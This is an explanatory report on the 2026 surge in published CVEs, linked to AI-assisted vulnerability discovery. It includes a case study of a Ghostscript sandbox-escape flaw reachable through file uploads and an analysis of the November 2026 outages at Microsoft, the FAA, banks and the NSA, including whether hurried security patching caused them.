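On 13 November VulnCheck's count of CVEs published in 2026 reached 100,222. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck had used a figure of 93,450 in a post four days earlier, and new entries at the usual pace would not explain so large a gap. The exact date on which the total passed 100,000 is uncertain, but every count was roughly double the 2025 total with weeks of the year left.

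Most of the growth came late in the year. Google's figures show 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). A recount of CVE records found 17,049 in October, nearly four times as many as in October 2025, and 89,849 in total through October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Subtracting October's records and the 57,883 that Zero Day Clock counted through August leaves about 14,900 for September.

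The increase was larger than professional forecasters expected. In February, before Mythos Preview, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast that the year's total would comfortably pass 50,000, Computer Weekly reported, with a range of possible outcomes extending to about 100,000. In June, Gamblin and Leverett (2026), in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, found that the count was 46% ahead of that forecast. They raised FIRST's projection to about 66,000 and cited AI-assisted discovery as a reason extreme outcomes had become more likely. The count passed 66,000 in September.

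Attackers are known to have exploited only a small part of this total. Bressers put the number at 1,363, or about 1.4%. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck describes that share as steady, but a steady share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. Miravi reports in *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* that at the end of that year VulnCheck had recorded only 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 new ones, or about 1%. The two years are hard to compare because attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication, so the 2025 figure has probably risen since, and the 2026 figure probably will too.

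Google, which counts exploited flaws more narrowly, recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. In the recount, the flaws most in need of urgent patching, those on CISA's list or with high odds of exploitation, had not grown much in number. The size of the increase depends on the measure, but none of them shows real attacks growing as fast as Microsoft's list of fixes.

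Trend Micro (2026) found that the critical share of all catalogued flaws had roughly halved as the total grew. This differs from the pattern in Microsoft's releases. A doubling of CVEs therefore does not imply a doubling of critical ones, but administrators still need time to sort through a long list of mostly harmless flaws.

### "Negative seven days"

On 17 November the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth posted that the mean time to exploit had fallen to "negative seven days". Taken literally, this means attackers on average start using a flaw a week before its fix comes out. Lichtenberg reports the figure as Perlroth's claim and names no study, so his readers cannot check which flaws it covers or over what period.

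Even if the figure is accurate, it is easy to misread. The average time to exploit covers only flaws that somebody has attacked, so it leaves out the vast majority of CVEs. A few very early attacks can also pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, even though companies had five days to patch nine of the ten flaws.

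Lichtenberg contrasts the claim with less dramatic public figures. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's CVE appearing and attackers exploiting it fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using publicly released demonstration code happened within 48 hours of the code's release. The three figures measure time from different events and cover different flaws, so they can't be combined into a trend. VulnCheck's is the most useful for judging change because it compares two periods by the same method.

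A negative time to exploit also supports rushed patching less than it appears to, because customers can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet. Quick patching protects only the customers attackers haven't reached when the fix arrives.

Attacks that follow a fix make a stronger case for patching quickly, because the customer has a fix to install. Google concluded that exploitation grew in 2026 mainly because attackers rapidly turned serious flaws into working attacks, without a flood of previously unknown flaws. Its analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to discover new flaws.

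### How much of the increase is AI?

Bressers told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". CVE records don't show whether AI found a flaw, so Bressers's claim is an informed judgement. IBM's security researchers counted a 578% rise in disclosures across Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and Apache through September, but cautioned that their data "does not establish a direct causal relationship" with AI.

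Outsiders can trace few of the year's CVEs to Anthropic. In April VulnCheck found 40 credited to the company's researchers, only one of which mentioned Project Glasswing. By 9 November it had found 442, about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers had exploited two of them. This count is a minimum because it can miss flaws that partners quietly fix in their own products. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reports also have no CVE record yet. By early November, its 5,087 reports had produced 230 records.

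More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings have been marked as duplicates, nearly all since September. VulnCheck had warned that other people would report the same flaws first while the findings waited in the queue. If that is the main reason, many groups are now searching the same code with similar success, which would fit Bressers's view that AI's effect goes far beyond one company.

Some of the growth comes from changes in how flaws are catalogued and disclosed rather than from finding more of them. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, as Zero Day Clock points out, so more flaws that would once have gone uncatalogued get an entry. The Linux kernel team assigns numbers very freely because "any bug could be a security bug", and knows that some of its entries are not real vulnerabilities. jericho.blog (2026) notes that this policy made the team the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025.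 Laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also push companies to disclose flaws. YesWeHack's *CVE surge* cites Jerry Gamblin, who tracks CVE numbers, as doubting that such pressures explained an earlier record year. Open-source software and WordPress, widely used software for running websites, were more important.

There is also more code that could contain flaws. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that first appeared in late 2025, had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle or Adobe. People now routinely have AI write software, which Computer Weekly's account of the February forecast mentions as a likely influence on the previous year's total. AI may therefore add to the catalogue both by finding flaws and by writing code that contains new ones. New code is only part of the explanation, since some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were 16 or 27 years old.

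The number of new entries in the catalogue rose by about 20% in 2025. Another rise of 20% would have meant about 47,500 new entries by the end of October 2026. The recount found 89,849, which is about 42,000 above that trend. This excess makes up more than four-fifths of the increase over 2025. Looser numbering and AI-written code must account for some of it, but both had been building up before 2026, and neither is an obvious reason for the monthly count to triple between January and October. Better AI search is an obvious reason, which makes Bressers's "majority" plausible.

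Public counts also leave out much of what companies find in their own systems. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and now a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI was "enabling enterprises to find 10 times more vulnerabilities". She gave no data for the estimate. Her figure is well above the growth in CVEs, but both could be right, because a flaw in a company's private software normally gets no CVE number. Anthropic, for example, has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A bank that searches its own payment software in the same way has to write, test and install every fix itself, on top of handling its suppliers' patches.

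## September to November 2026: the Ghostscript flaw

A company can install a supplier's patch only if it knows it uses the software, and many companies don't know they use Ghostscript. Ghostscript turns PostScript and PDF files into images or printed pages. The security firm Software Secured traces its use back to 1988. Many Linux distributions, which are packaged versions of Linux, come with it installed. Programs such as the office suite LibreOffice and the print system CUPS also run it in the background.

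In July 2026 the security firm pwn.ai found that a malicious document could make Ghostscript run commands on the server processing it. Artifex, the company that develops Ghostscript, fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-125396) in version 10.08.0 on 8 September. Ten weeks later, some Linux distributions still offered no fix.

### How a website comes to depend on Ghostscript

PostScript is a programming language for describing pages, so a PostScript file is a program that Ghostscript has to run to draw the page. Because the file may come from a stranger, Ghostscript runs it in a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to stop it from opening other files or running commands. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It was in Ghostscript's font-loading code, and a malicious document could use it to switch off the sandbox.

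Suppose a recruitment site shows a small preview of each file that applicants upload. Its developers probably use an image library such as ImageMagick to draw the previews. The library inspects each file and passes PostScript to Ghostscript, although the site's own code contains no reference to Ghostscript.

*How We Hacked the Pipes* (Paulos Yibelo, 2026) describes how pwn.ai checked which libraries start Ghostscript. In one set of tests, the firm traced 145 harmless calls to 29 image-handling interfaces. Several widely used libraries started Ghostscript when they received PostScript, even if the file's name ended in .png. Others, including the standard image decoders for Java and Go, did not. A site's exposure therefore depends on libraries that its owner may never have chosen. Some image software has Ghostscript built in, so Ghostscript doesn't show up as a separate program on the server.

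pwn.ai made a command run through about ten common applications, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026). On Debian 13, a Linux distribution, an anonymous print job sent to a shared queue was enough. With the webmail program Roundcube, the recipient only had to open the email carrying the attachment. Public upload forms built with two WordPress plugins needed no login.

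The commands ran under low-privilege accounts, and many of the routes depended on settings that only some sites use, such as letting anyone upload files to a wiki. KBY Technologies' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396* adds that pwn.ai's list includes programs for which the firm only mapped a possible route in the source code.

KBY Technologies also explains why an administrator might underrate the flaw. The security advisory scores its severity at 8.5 out of 10 and classifies it as local, which normally means that an attacker must already have some access to the machine. That is accurate for Ghostscript on its own, but if a website passes strangers' files to Ghostscript, an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet.

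### Old code and AI search

Ken Sharp, the Artifex developer who handled the fix, called the faulty step "an ancient piece of code", well known to be a vulnerability but hard to remove. Its exact age is unclear, but security researchers have worried about this part of Ghostscript since at least 2018, when a flaw gave documents access to a privileged internal command. In *ghostscript*, a message to a security mailing list, Google's Tavis Ormandy (2018) strongly recommended disabling image software's links to Ghostscript by default and phasing out the processing of untrusted PostScript. In *PDF interpreter*, Sharp (2019) closed another route to the same command and reviewed every place that used it. The 2026 flaw also involves that command.

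Human experts had therefore identified the danger and a remedy before AI models could search for flaws. But reviewing old code by hand is slow, and Sharp's review missed at least one route.

iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* credits AI in its headline. That fits the firm's earlier work on ImageMagick, which led it to Ghostscript. In that project, according to heise online's *AI finds critical ImageMagick vulnerabilities in default configurations*, the researchers set an AI tool to work on a web application that processed invoices. The tool picked out ImageMagick as a way in, installed a copy in its own sandbox and found a chain of flaws. For the Ghostscript work, the division of labour is less clear. Yibelo writes that "we" asked which interpreters ordinary features could reach, and whether those interpreters could safely process the files.

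AI's role in another search for Ghostscript flaws is better documented. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* credits Claude Mythos Preview with a batch of findings that the security firm Trail of Bits checked and reported. The batch contained six flaws, all rated high severity, and Trail of Bits sent a patch for each.

### From discovery to distribution

pwn.ai's *Upload2Shell* (2026), named after the firm's nickname for the flaw, gives most of the dates. Where it says only that something happened "by" a certain date, the table gives the longest possible interval.

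| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | pwn.ai finds the flaw | 0 |
| By 30 July | pwn.ai sends Google proof that its document service is exposed | up to 3 |
| 12 August | WordPress closes its own route to Ghostscript | 16 |
| By 2 September | pwn.ai reports the flaw to Artifex | up to 37 |
| 8 September | Artifex releases version 10.08.0 | 43 |
| 25 September | pwn.ai announces its research | 60 |
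| 10 October | Debian releases the version 13 package it now lists as fixed | 75 |
| 21 October | Ubuntu releases fixes for seven versions | 86 |
| 9 November | The flaw receives its CVE number | 105 |
| 10 November | Google closes its route to Ghostscript | 106 |
| 17 November | Yibelo publishes the technical details | 113 |

Writing the fix was probably one of the quicker steps. If pwn.ai's report reached Artifex on 2 September, the latest possible date, the company took six days. In February, by contrast, a finished fix was already in the public code while Ghostscript's users waited for a release.

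pwn.ai may have taken five weeks to tell Artifex, although it had contacted Google within three days. Meanwhile, WordPress described its August fix as stopping malicious uploads on sites that used Ghostscript. Attackers who read the notice had a clue 27 days before Artifex's fix came out, though nobody has reported an attack that followed from it.

Many servers get Ghostscript from their Linux distribution instead of from Artifex. Debian took 32 days after Artifex's release to publish its current fix for version 13, and Ubuntu took 43. In mid-November pwn.ai's survey still listed Debian 12 as vulnerable, and Amazon's versions of Linux did not yet have a fix.

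Some of this delay makes the fix safer to install. For version 13, Debian added the repair to the older Ghostscript 10.05.1 instead of moving to 10.08.0. This practice, called backporting, changes as little as possible, so the repair is less likely to disrupt other programs.

On 25 September, pwn.ai announced that "one zeroday" had let it run commands without logging in on eleven named products and services, "among many more". A zero-day is normally a flaw without a fix, but Artifex had released a fix 17 days earlier. The post, as pwn.ai reproduces it, doesn't name Ghostscript, so administrators running one of the products couldn't learn from it what to update. pwn.ai also credited too much to a single flaw. It now attributes its result at Dropbox to a different Ghostscript flaw, and attacking WordPress itself requires an account that can upload files.

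The firm did not apply for a CVE number until 6 November, two months after the fix. Many companies find out what to patch by comparing their software with the CVE catalogue, and the catalogue had no entry for this flaw until 9 November.

It did have an entry for another serious flaw that version 10.08.0 fixed, CVE-2026-39919, which is easily confused with pwn.ai's. That flaw is in the handling of JPEG 2000 images and has a severity score of 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *PDF処理ソフト「Ghostscript」の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese report from 13 October. A company that installed 10.08.0 to fix the JPEG 2000 flaw also fixed pwn.ai's, perhaps without knowing it. *Ghostscript CVE-2026-39919*, by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, describes attackers as already using the JPEG 2000 flaw, while The Hacker News knew of no attacks through pwn.ai's flaw as of 22 November.

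### Copies that an update does not reach

An administrator who has installed the distribution's fix may still be running vulnerable copies of Ghostscript. Developers often ship an application as a container image, which bundles it with its own copies of the programs it needs. A server might have one copy of Ghostscript that came with Linux and three more inside containers that convert invoices, preview email attachments and archive scanned letters. Updating Linux replaces only the first copy, and the other three stay unchanged until somebody rebuilds or replaces each container.

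Commercial products also include copies of Ghostscript. Plesk, a program for managing web servers, included Ghostscript 9.54.0 in the version that pwn.ai tested. An additional security layer blocked the attack when switched on, so attackers can't always exploit an old copy. But customers have to know the copy exists before they can check whether anything protects it.

Even when administrators find a copy, they may not be able to tell from its version number whether it has been repaired. Debian's repaired package is still called 10.05.1, so a rule that treats everything before 10.08.0 as unsafe would wrongly flag it. Cyberdine Systems had the same problem with the JPEG 2000 flaw because its server ran version 9.55.0 with the repair already added. A distribution can also backport one repair without the other, so an administrator has to look up each flaw in the package's change history.

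WordPress's August fix blocks malicious files at upload but doesn't remove the flaw in Ghostscript. A print queue on the same server could still pass a malicious file to an old copy of Ghostscript. Ghostscript's own fix has been available since September, so for KBY Technologies the hard part is finding which systems still run an old copy.

Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29510* (2024), on an earlier escape from Ghostscript's sandbox, had already advised companies to check whether their products used Ghostscript indirectly. Companies that keep an inventory of their software components can check this quickly. Software Secured, which monitors clients' systems for such flaws, says it found, confirmed and helped to fix one client's exposure through ImageMagick within 24 hours of a public disclosure. The firm sells this service and presumably chose a case that went well, but the example suggests that much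 of the usual delay comes from not knowing which systems are exposed.

### The flaw and the November outages

The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) opens by comparing software to "a house of cards", an image it connects with Yibelo. The comparison suits Ghostscript, because many programs depend on it without their owners' knowledge. But a hidden flaw leads to the outages predicted in the headline only if someone exploits it or fixing it breaks something.

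*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the newspaper's reporter Dustin Volz on flaws that people had overlooked for decades and AI is now finding. Volz's example was another piece of old code, written in Java.

No known report links the Ghostscript flaw or its fix to any of the November outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, say the month's failures apparently stemmed from "routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions", which is too general to implicate Ghostscript. The failures at Microsoft and in air traffic control came before Yibelo's article of 17 November, so alarm at its details cannot have caused them. A faulty Ghostscript patch would most likely stop previews, file conversion or printing, which could be serious for a bank that processes scanned documents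 but would be unlikely to ground aircraft.

pwn.ai took at most three days to go from finding the flaw to demonstrating it on Google's service, while some Linux users were still waiting for a fix in mid-November. The case supports the patch velocity argument's premise that flaws are found faster than fixes are deployed. The known delays were long, however, so it doesn't support the argument's next step, that organizations rush their fixes.

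Waiting was also defensible. Since 2021, CISA had promoted fixing flaws that attackers were using before those with no recorded attacks, and security teams had plenty of other work that week. Decipher's *Outages, Patches, and 2Shell Hell* (2026), a podcast about the outages, covers newly named flaws in Java, Ruby, PHP and the web server Nginx, and reports, citing GreyNoise's data, that nobody was exploiting anything on a mass scale.

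That could change quickly for Ghostscript. Codean Labs published its account of the earlier sandbox flaw in July 2024, and Paganini (2024) reported in *Critical Ghostscript flaw exploited in the wild* that attackers were using the flaw by 8 July. If attackers start using pwn.ai's flaw as quickly, companies that have not yet looked for their hidden copies will have to find them, test the fix and install it within days.

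## 12–17 November 2026: what failed and what the operators said

From 12 to 17 November 2026, failures affected Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The operators gave separate explanations. The NSA failure was the only one that a senior official publicly blamed on security patching.

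### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of workplace software. People reach their mailboxes through gateway servers, which receive and forward each request. In July, Microsoft began rolling out a fix for the software on these gateways. The fix passed load testing, which checks how a program performs under heavy traffic, and ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble.

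The update contained a defect that caused problems only under certain kinds of load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the defect as lock contention inside an internal Windows process. A lock lets one task at a time use shared data while other tasks wait. If too many tasks compete for the same lock, the waiting tasks can use up a server's processor time and memory until it stops answering requests. The newest servers suffered most because they have more processor cores and so run more tasks at once. Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on machines with fewer cores. The company usually tests on older and weaker systems because it expects an update to overload those first, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

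Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), finalised on 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity. Traffic from Teams, the chat and video-meeting service, had shifted to the gateways that handle Exchange Online. North American traffic then peaked. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

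Microsoft explained the missing capacity differently in the preliminary report it gave customers on 15 November. It attributed a loss of nearly 14% to a separate issue the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). That issue may have been part of the maintenance, or Microsoft may have corrected its explanation. Both reports give the same account of the defect and the Teams traffic.

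The failure then spread from server to server. When one gateway stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic controls sent its users to working gateways, which then hit the same defect. If 100 servers normally share the load equally and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. If ten of those fail, the remaining 76 each carry about 32% more than usual, and the next failures come sooner. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive.

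Recovery was slow for two reasons. The backlog of waiting requests overwhelmed servers again as they came back online. Microsoft's usual first remedy, undoing the latest changes, had no effect because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the gateway code to its earlier state, then restart the servers in groups. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft started deploying that update about 15 hours after recognizing the problem.

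Most Exchange Online users could not open their mailboxes, and many emails arrived late. Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, received reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). Some offices went back to phone calls and pen and paper. Other services fared better because Microsoft could move them to different gateways, but it could not do this on a large scale for Exchange Online. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the disruption.

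Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the start of the outage to 11 November, while Microsoft's final report gives 12 November. The Straits Times' timeline explains the difference. One of the outage's triggers came just after 8 p.m. New York time on 11 November, when Microsoft's systems automatically rerouted the Teams traffic. Scattered servers failed during the next 15 hours. The widespread disruption that customers experienced began at 11:20 a.m. on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 11:10 a.m. the next day. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), even the rerouting happened on 12 November, at about 1 a.m.

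Microsoft kept the incident open for another 12 hours while it monitored the servers and cleared delayed email. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the final report, gives 04:15 UTC on 14 November as the time Microsoft declared the incident resolved. Some of the planned improvements run into 2027, and others have no date yet. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service outage* that Microsoft also declared a "Code Red", an internal alert for urgent work on the problem.

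On 22 November, Microsoft president Brad Smith denied that AI or a cyberattack had caused the outage. He called it "a perfect storm" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), which fits the final report's account of a hidden defect combining with three ordinary conditions. In the same interview, speaking about organizations in general, he warned that hurried patching increases the risk of failures, especially on older systems (Silverman, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, 2026).

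Microsoft has not said whether the July fix closed a vulnerability or repaired an ordinary fault. When Grantham-Philips and colleagues asked the company for more information, a press contact had nothing to add immediately. Even if it was a security fix, its history still differs from that of an emergency patch installed within hours. As with CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024, the tests ran but did not reproduce the conditions in which the software failed.

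### The nationwide ground stop, 13 November

The air traffic network failed about four hours after Microsoft's customers began getting their email back. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, communications and radar systems became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 45 minutes later (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

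The news-summary site AiSeek gives the largest estimate of the effects. Its *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026) also puts the number of stranded travelers in the hundreds of thousands. CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 15, 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of tens of thousands for passengers still struggling to finish their journeys over the weekend, so both could be right.

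The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, was replacing the old copper lines in its telecommunications network with fiber. Its contractor, L3Harris, had finished more than 70% of the work. The FAA first blamed the ground stop on an equipment issue during this upgrade, and Duffy linked the issue to L3Harris's work on old technology at a remote location (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Duffy also blamed a faulty router (a device that directs data between parts of a network) during routine maintenance, as Boggs (2026) reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*.

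Duffy later said the router had sent more than 1,000 connection requests every four to five seconds, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Suspends Telecom Upgrade Tied to Nov. 13 U.S. Ground Stop* (2026). The requests disrupted communications with aircraft and some radar feeds. Investigators were considering whether a faulty router or an installation error had caused them. The FAA halted the upgrade, and Duffy said he could not guarantee that the network would keep working indefinitely.

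L3Harris gave a fuller account on 30 November, the day before FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was due to testify to a House subcommittee. The company said that two types of router on the network were incompatible, and that moving one circuit from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. The system then received more messages than it could handle. L3Harris said it had taken immediate measures to prevent a repeat and had asked the router manufacturer for a software change as a permanent fix. It did not name the manufacturer or the router types.

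The two accounts can fit together. A router that fails to negotiate a connection with an incompatible neighbor may keep retrying, which would look like the flood of requests that Duffy described. But the accounts differ about responsibility, because a faulty router is one broken device, while an incompatibility means that someone combined equipment without discovering that it could not work together. L3Harris has an obvious interest in which explanation investigators accept. The company says it investigated with the FAA and the hardware suppliers, but an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that there was no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

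Neither the FAA nor L3Harris has blamed a security fix. Both describe work to modernize the network, which would have been necessary whether or not AI was finding software flaws. L3Harris requested the software change in response to the outage, so the change cannot have caused it.

On the day of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that government upgrades had overwhelmed the FAA's older system, which is close to the agency's own account. Three days later, on Fox News, he passed on an unnamed industry contact's theory that "super intelligence" was responsible. Kuo notes that Bedford had already said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the failure. Duffy said that the FAA's new AI traffic tool had played no part. By 17 November Mullin had stopped mentioning superintelligence and said the failure came from installing new technology on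 very old computer systems.

### Banks and United Airlines, 16 November

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions. The bank said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems. The delays affected its customers and other people sending money to related accounts.

Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist also reported problems that day, mostly with logging in. Such reports are weaker evidence than a statement from the bank, because someone who cannot complete a payment to a Chase account may blame their own bank even if its systems are working. But that would not explain failed logins, so some of these banks may have had problems of their own.

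JPMorgan Chase did not publicly connect its software bug to a security fix. Wall Street executives reportedly told lawmakers in private that their outages came from attempts to repair flaws that AI had found. JPMorgan's public statement is compatible with that account but doesn't confirm it.

United Airlines also had a system failure that Monday, which delayed departing flights for about 90 minutes. United called it a technology issue and said it had resolved it. The failure was separate from the FAA's ground stop, which affected every airline and had ended three days earlier. United's explanation is too vague to show whether a change to its systems caused the failure, let alone whether that change was a security fix.

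### The NSA, Apple and Marriott, 17 November

On Tuesday 17 November, an internal network that the NSA uses to exchange classified information went offline. The agency, which collects and analyses foreign communications for the US government, said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific on Fox News. He said that patching after October's alert about PHP, the website language affected by PHP2Shell, had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA that day. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he has access to the facts. His statement is the clearest public link between a security fix and any of the November outages.

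Clayton's explanation and the agency's are compatible. Organizations commonly install security fixes during scheduled maintenance, and restarting machines afterwards is a known risk. But if the work followed the ordinary maintenance schedule, the NSA may not have rushed it. Wiz had disclosed PHP2Shell on 21 October, 27 days before the outage. Neither explanation shows how much testing the agency did in that time or whether the patch was faulty.

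Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that work to close the PHP flaws also led to some limited outages and service delays elsewhere, but they do not name the organizations affected. These smaller failures support Clayton's general point that repairing PHP could interrupt a service, but they do not show what happened inside the NSA's network.

On the same day, Apple customers had trouble with the App Store, Apple Music, iCloud and AppleCare, the company's support service. Apple said an internal update had caused the outages. It did not say whether the update included a security fix.

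Marriott had sign-in problems on its website and app, which it attributed to a technical issue. In a quieter week, they would probably have received little national attention. Public lists of the November outages therefore mix very large failures with ones that people noticed partly because other services were also failing.

The table shows what the operators said publicly about each incident. Times are US Eastern.

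| Operator | Start | Duration | Effects | Stated cause | Was a security fix involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November, 11:20 a.m. | 23 hours 50 minutes | Most Exchange Online users lost access to email | Defect in a July gateway fix, combined with traffic changes and reduced capacity | Microsoft has not said what the July fix was for |
| FAA | 13 November, about 3:30 p.m. | 4 hours 45 minutes | About 18,000 flights disrupted | Router problem during a network upgrade; L3Harris blames incompatible routers | Neither the FAA nor L3Harris mentioned one |
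| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Not stated | Delayed transactions | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | Not mentioned publicly |
| United Airlines | 16 November | About 90 minutes | Delayed departures | Technology issue | Not mentioned |
| NSA | 17 November | Not stated | Classified internal network offline | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |
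| Apple | 17 November | Temporary | App Store, Apple Music, iCloud and AppleCare disrupted | Internal update | Not mentioned |
| Marriott | 17 November | Not stated | Problems signing in to the website and app | Technical issue | Not mentioned |

The last column mostly records that operators said nothing, which is weak evidence either way. A company has little reason to announce that it was fixing a vulnerability, since that could draw attackers to systems it had not yet fixed. But Apple's "internal update" and United's "technology issue" could equally describe an ordinary mistake or a failed patch.

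The two longest explanations also changed the most. During its outage, Microsoft partly blamed a failure in a recent server upgrade, but it later traced the problem to the July fix. The FAA first cited an equipment issue and then a faulty router, and L3Harris later described an incompatibility between two router types. The shorter statements from 16 and 17 November are also first accounts, and a full investigation might change them too.

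### Attacks in the same weeks

Attackers were also active in November, but the known attacks differed from the outages. Kuo reports that hackers placed code that steals credit card details on the websites of 178 organizations. Such code works best if the website stays up and customers keep entering their card numbers, so it can do a lot of damage without causing an outage.

Another attack breached an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The New York Times first reported it on 24 November, and a person familiar with the incident confirmed it to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. The system handled open-source intelligence, which analysts collect from public websites, commercial satellites and companies that sell data. The person said that the breach did not involve classified information and that the CIA had resolved the problem.

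Much of the material on the CIA system was public or nearly so, but the breach could still be serious because a foreign government might learn something from the material, particularly in combination with stolen secrets. It was unclear who was responsible or exactly what they had obtained. Nobody has publicly connected the breach to the failure of the NSA's classified network.

Warnings about newly found flaws added to the impression of a general attack. On 17 November, the day of the NSA and Apple outages, US cyber authorities urged organizations to install an update for Java, a programming language many large companies rely on. The update fixed a flaw that the security startup Calif had found with the help of AI. Such an urgent warning means that attackers could use a flaw, not necessarily that they have.

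### "Zero" sign of a link

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that cybercriminals or other attackers had caused them. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple and Marriott said they had no evidence of a cyberattack on their own systems. On 16 November, Mullin had put the chance of a cyberattack at about 2%. That estimate is compatible with the administration's statement, because investigators can have no evidence of an attack and still be unable to rule one out.

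Some politicians doubted that the failures were unrelated. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if they were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". He based his suspicion on their timing, but the published technical findings give it little support. A defect in Microsoft's own email gateways caused its disruption, while the FAA's came from routers on a telecommunications network. Microsoft's main disruption had also ended more than four hours before the ground stop began, and neither operator has said that its systems depend on the other's.

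The administration's denial does not rule out hurried patching as the cause of more than one outage. If two agencies rushed to repair the same PHP flaw in the same week and each lost a server when it restarted, an official could truthfully say that the incidents were not linked, because neither failure caused the other and no attacker was involved. Clayton's account of the NSA outage describes one failure caused by hurried patching, and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested on the same day that it had caused others too.

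## 17 November to 2 December 2026: the explanation and its reasoning

Parts of Warner's explanation were more than a year old. In September 2025 Rob Joyce, a cyber adviser in President Trump's first term, told a Google conference that finding flaws with AI would solve only part of the problem, because "we suck at patching". TechCentral.ie (2025) reports that he thought Google and other large companies might keep up, but he worried about the rest of the world's technology.

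After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "patch wave", in which many critical updates for all kinds of software would arrive at once. The centre advised organizations to turn on automatic updates wherever possible, according to eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning*, which leaves them little opportunity for testing. Trade journalists were already writing about patch velocity, as in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. At the Black Hat security conference, Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said that the backlog of unrepaired flaws was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*.

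These warnings were mostly about fixes coming too late, but in November people began to blame outages on rushed fixes.

### Perlroth's thread

Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, posted her thread on 17 November after hundreds of people asked her whether the world was ending. Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026) quotes it at length. She listed the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, the banks and the NSA. She wrote that AI had tripled the pace at which people found flaws and that attackers were using them sooner. She said this created "enormous pressure to compress patching windows and accelerate software updates", which made fixes more likely to break things.

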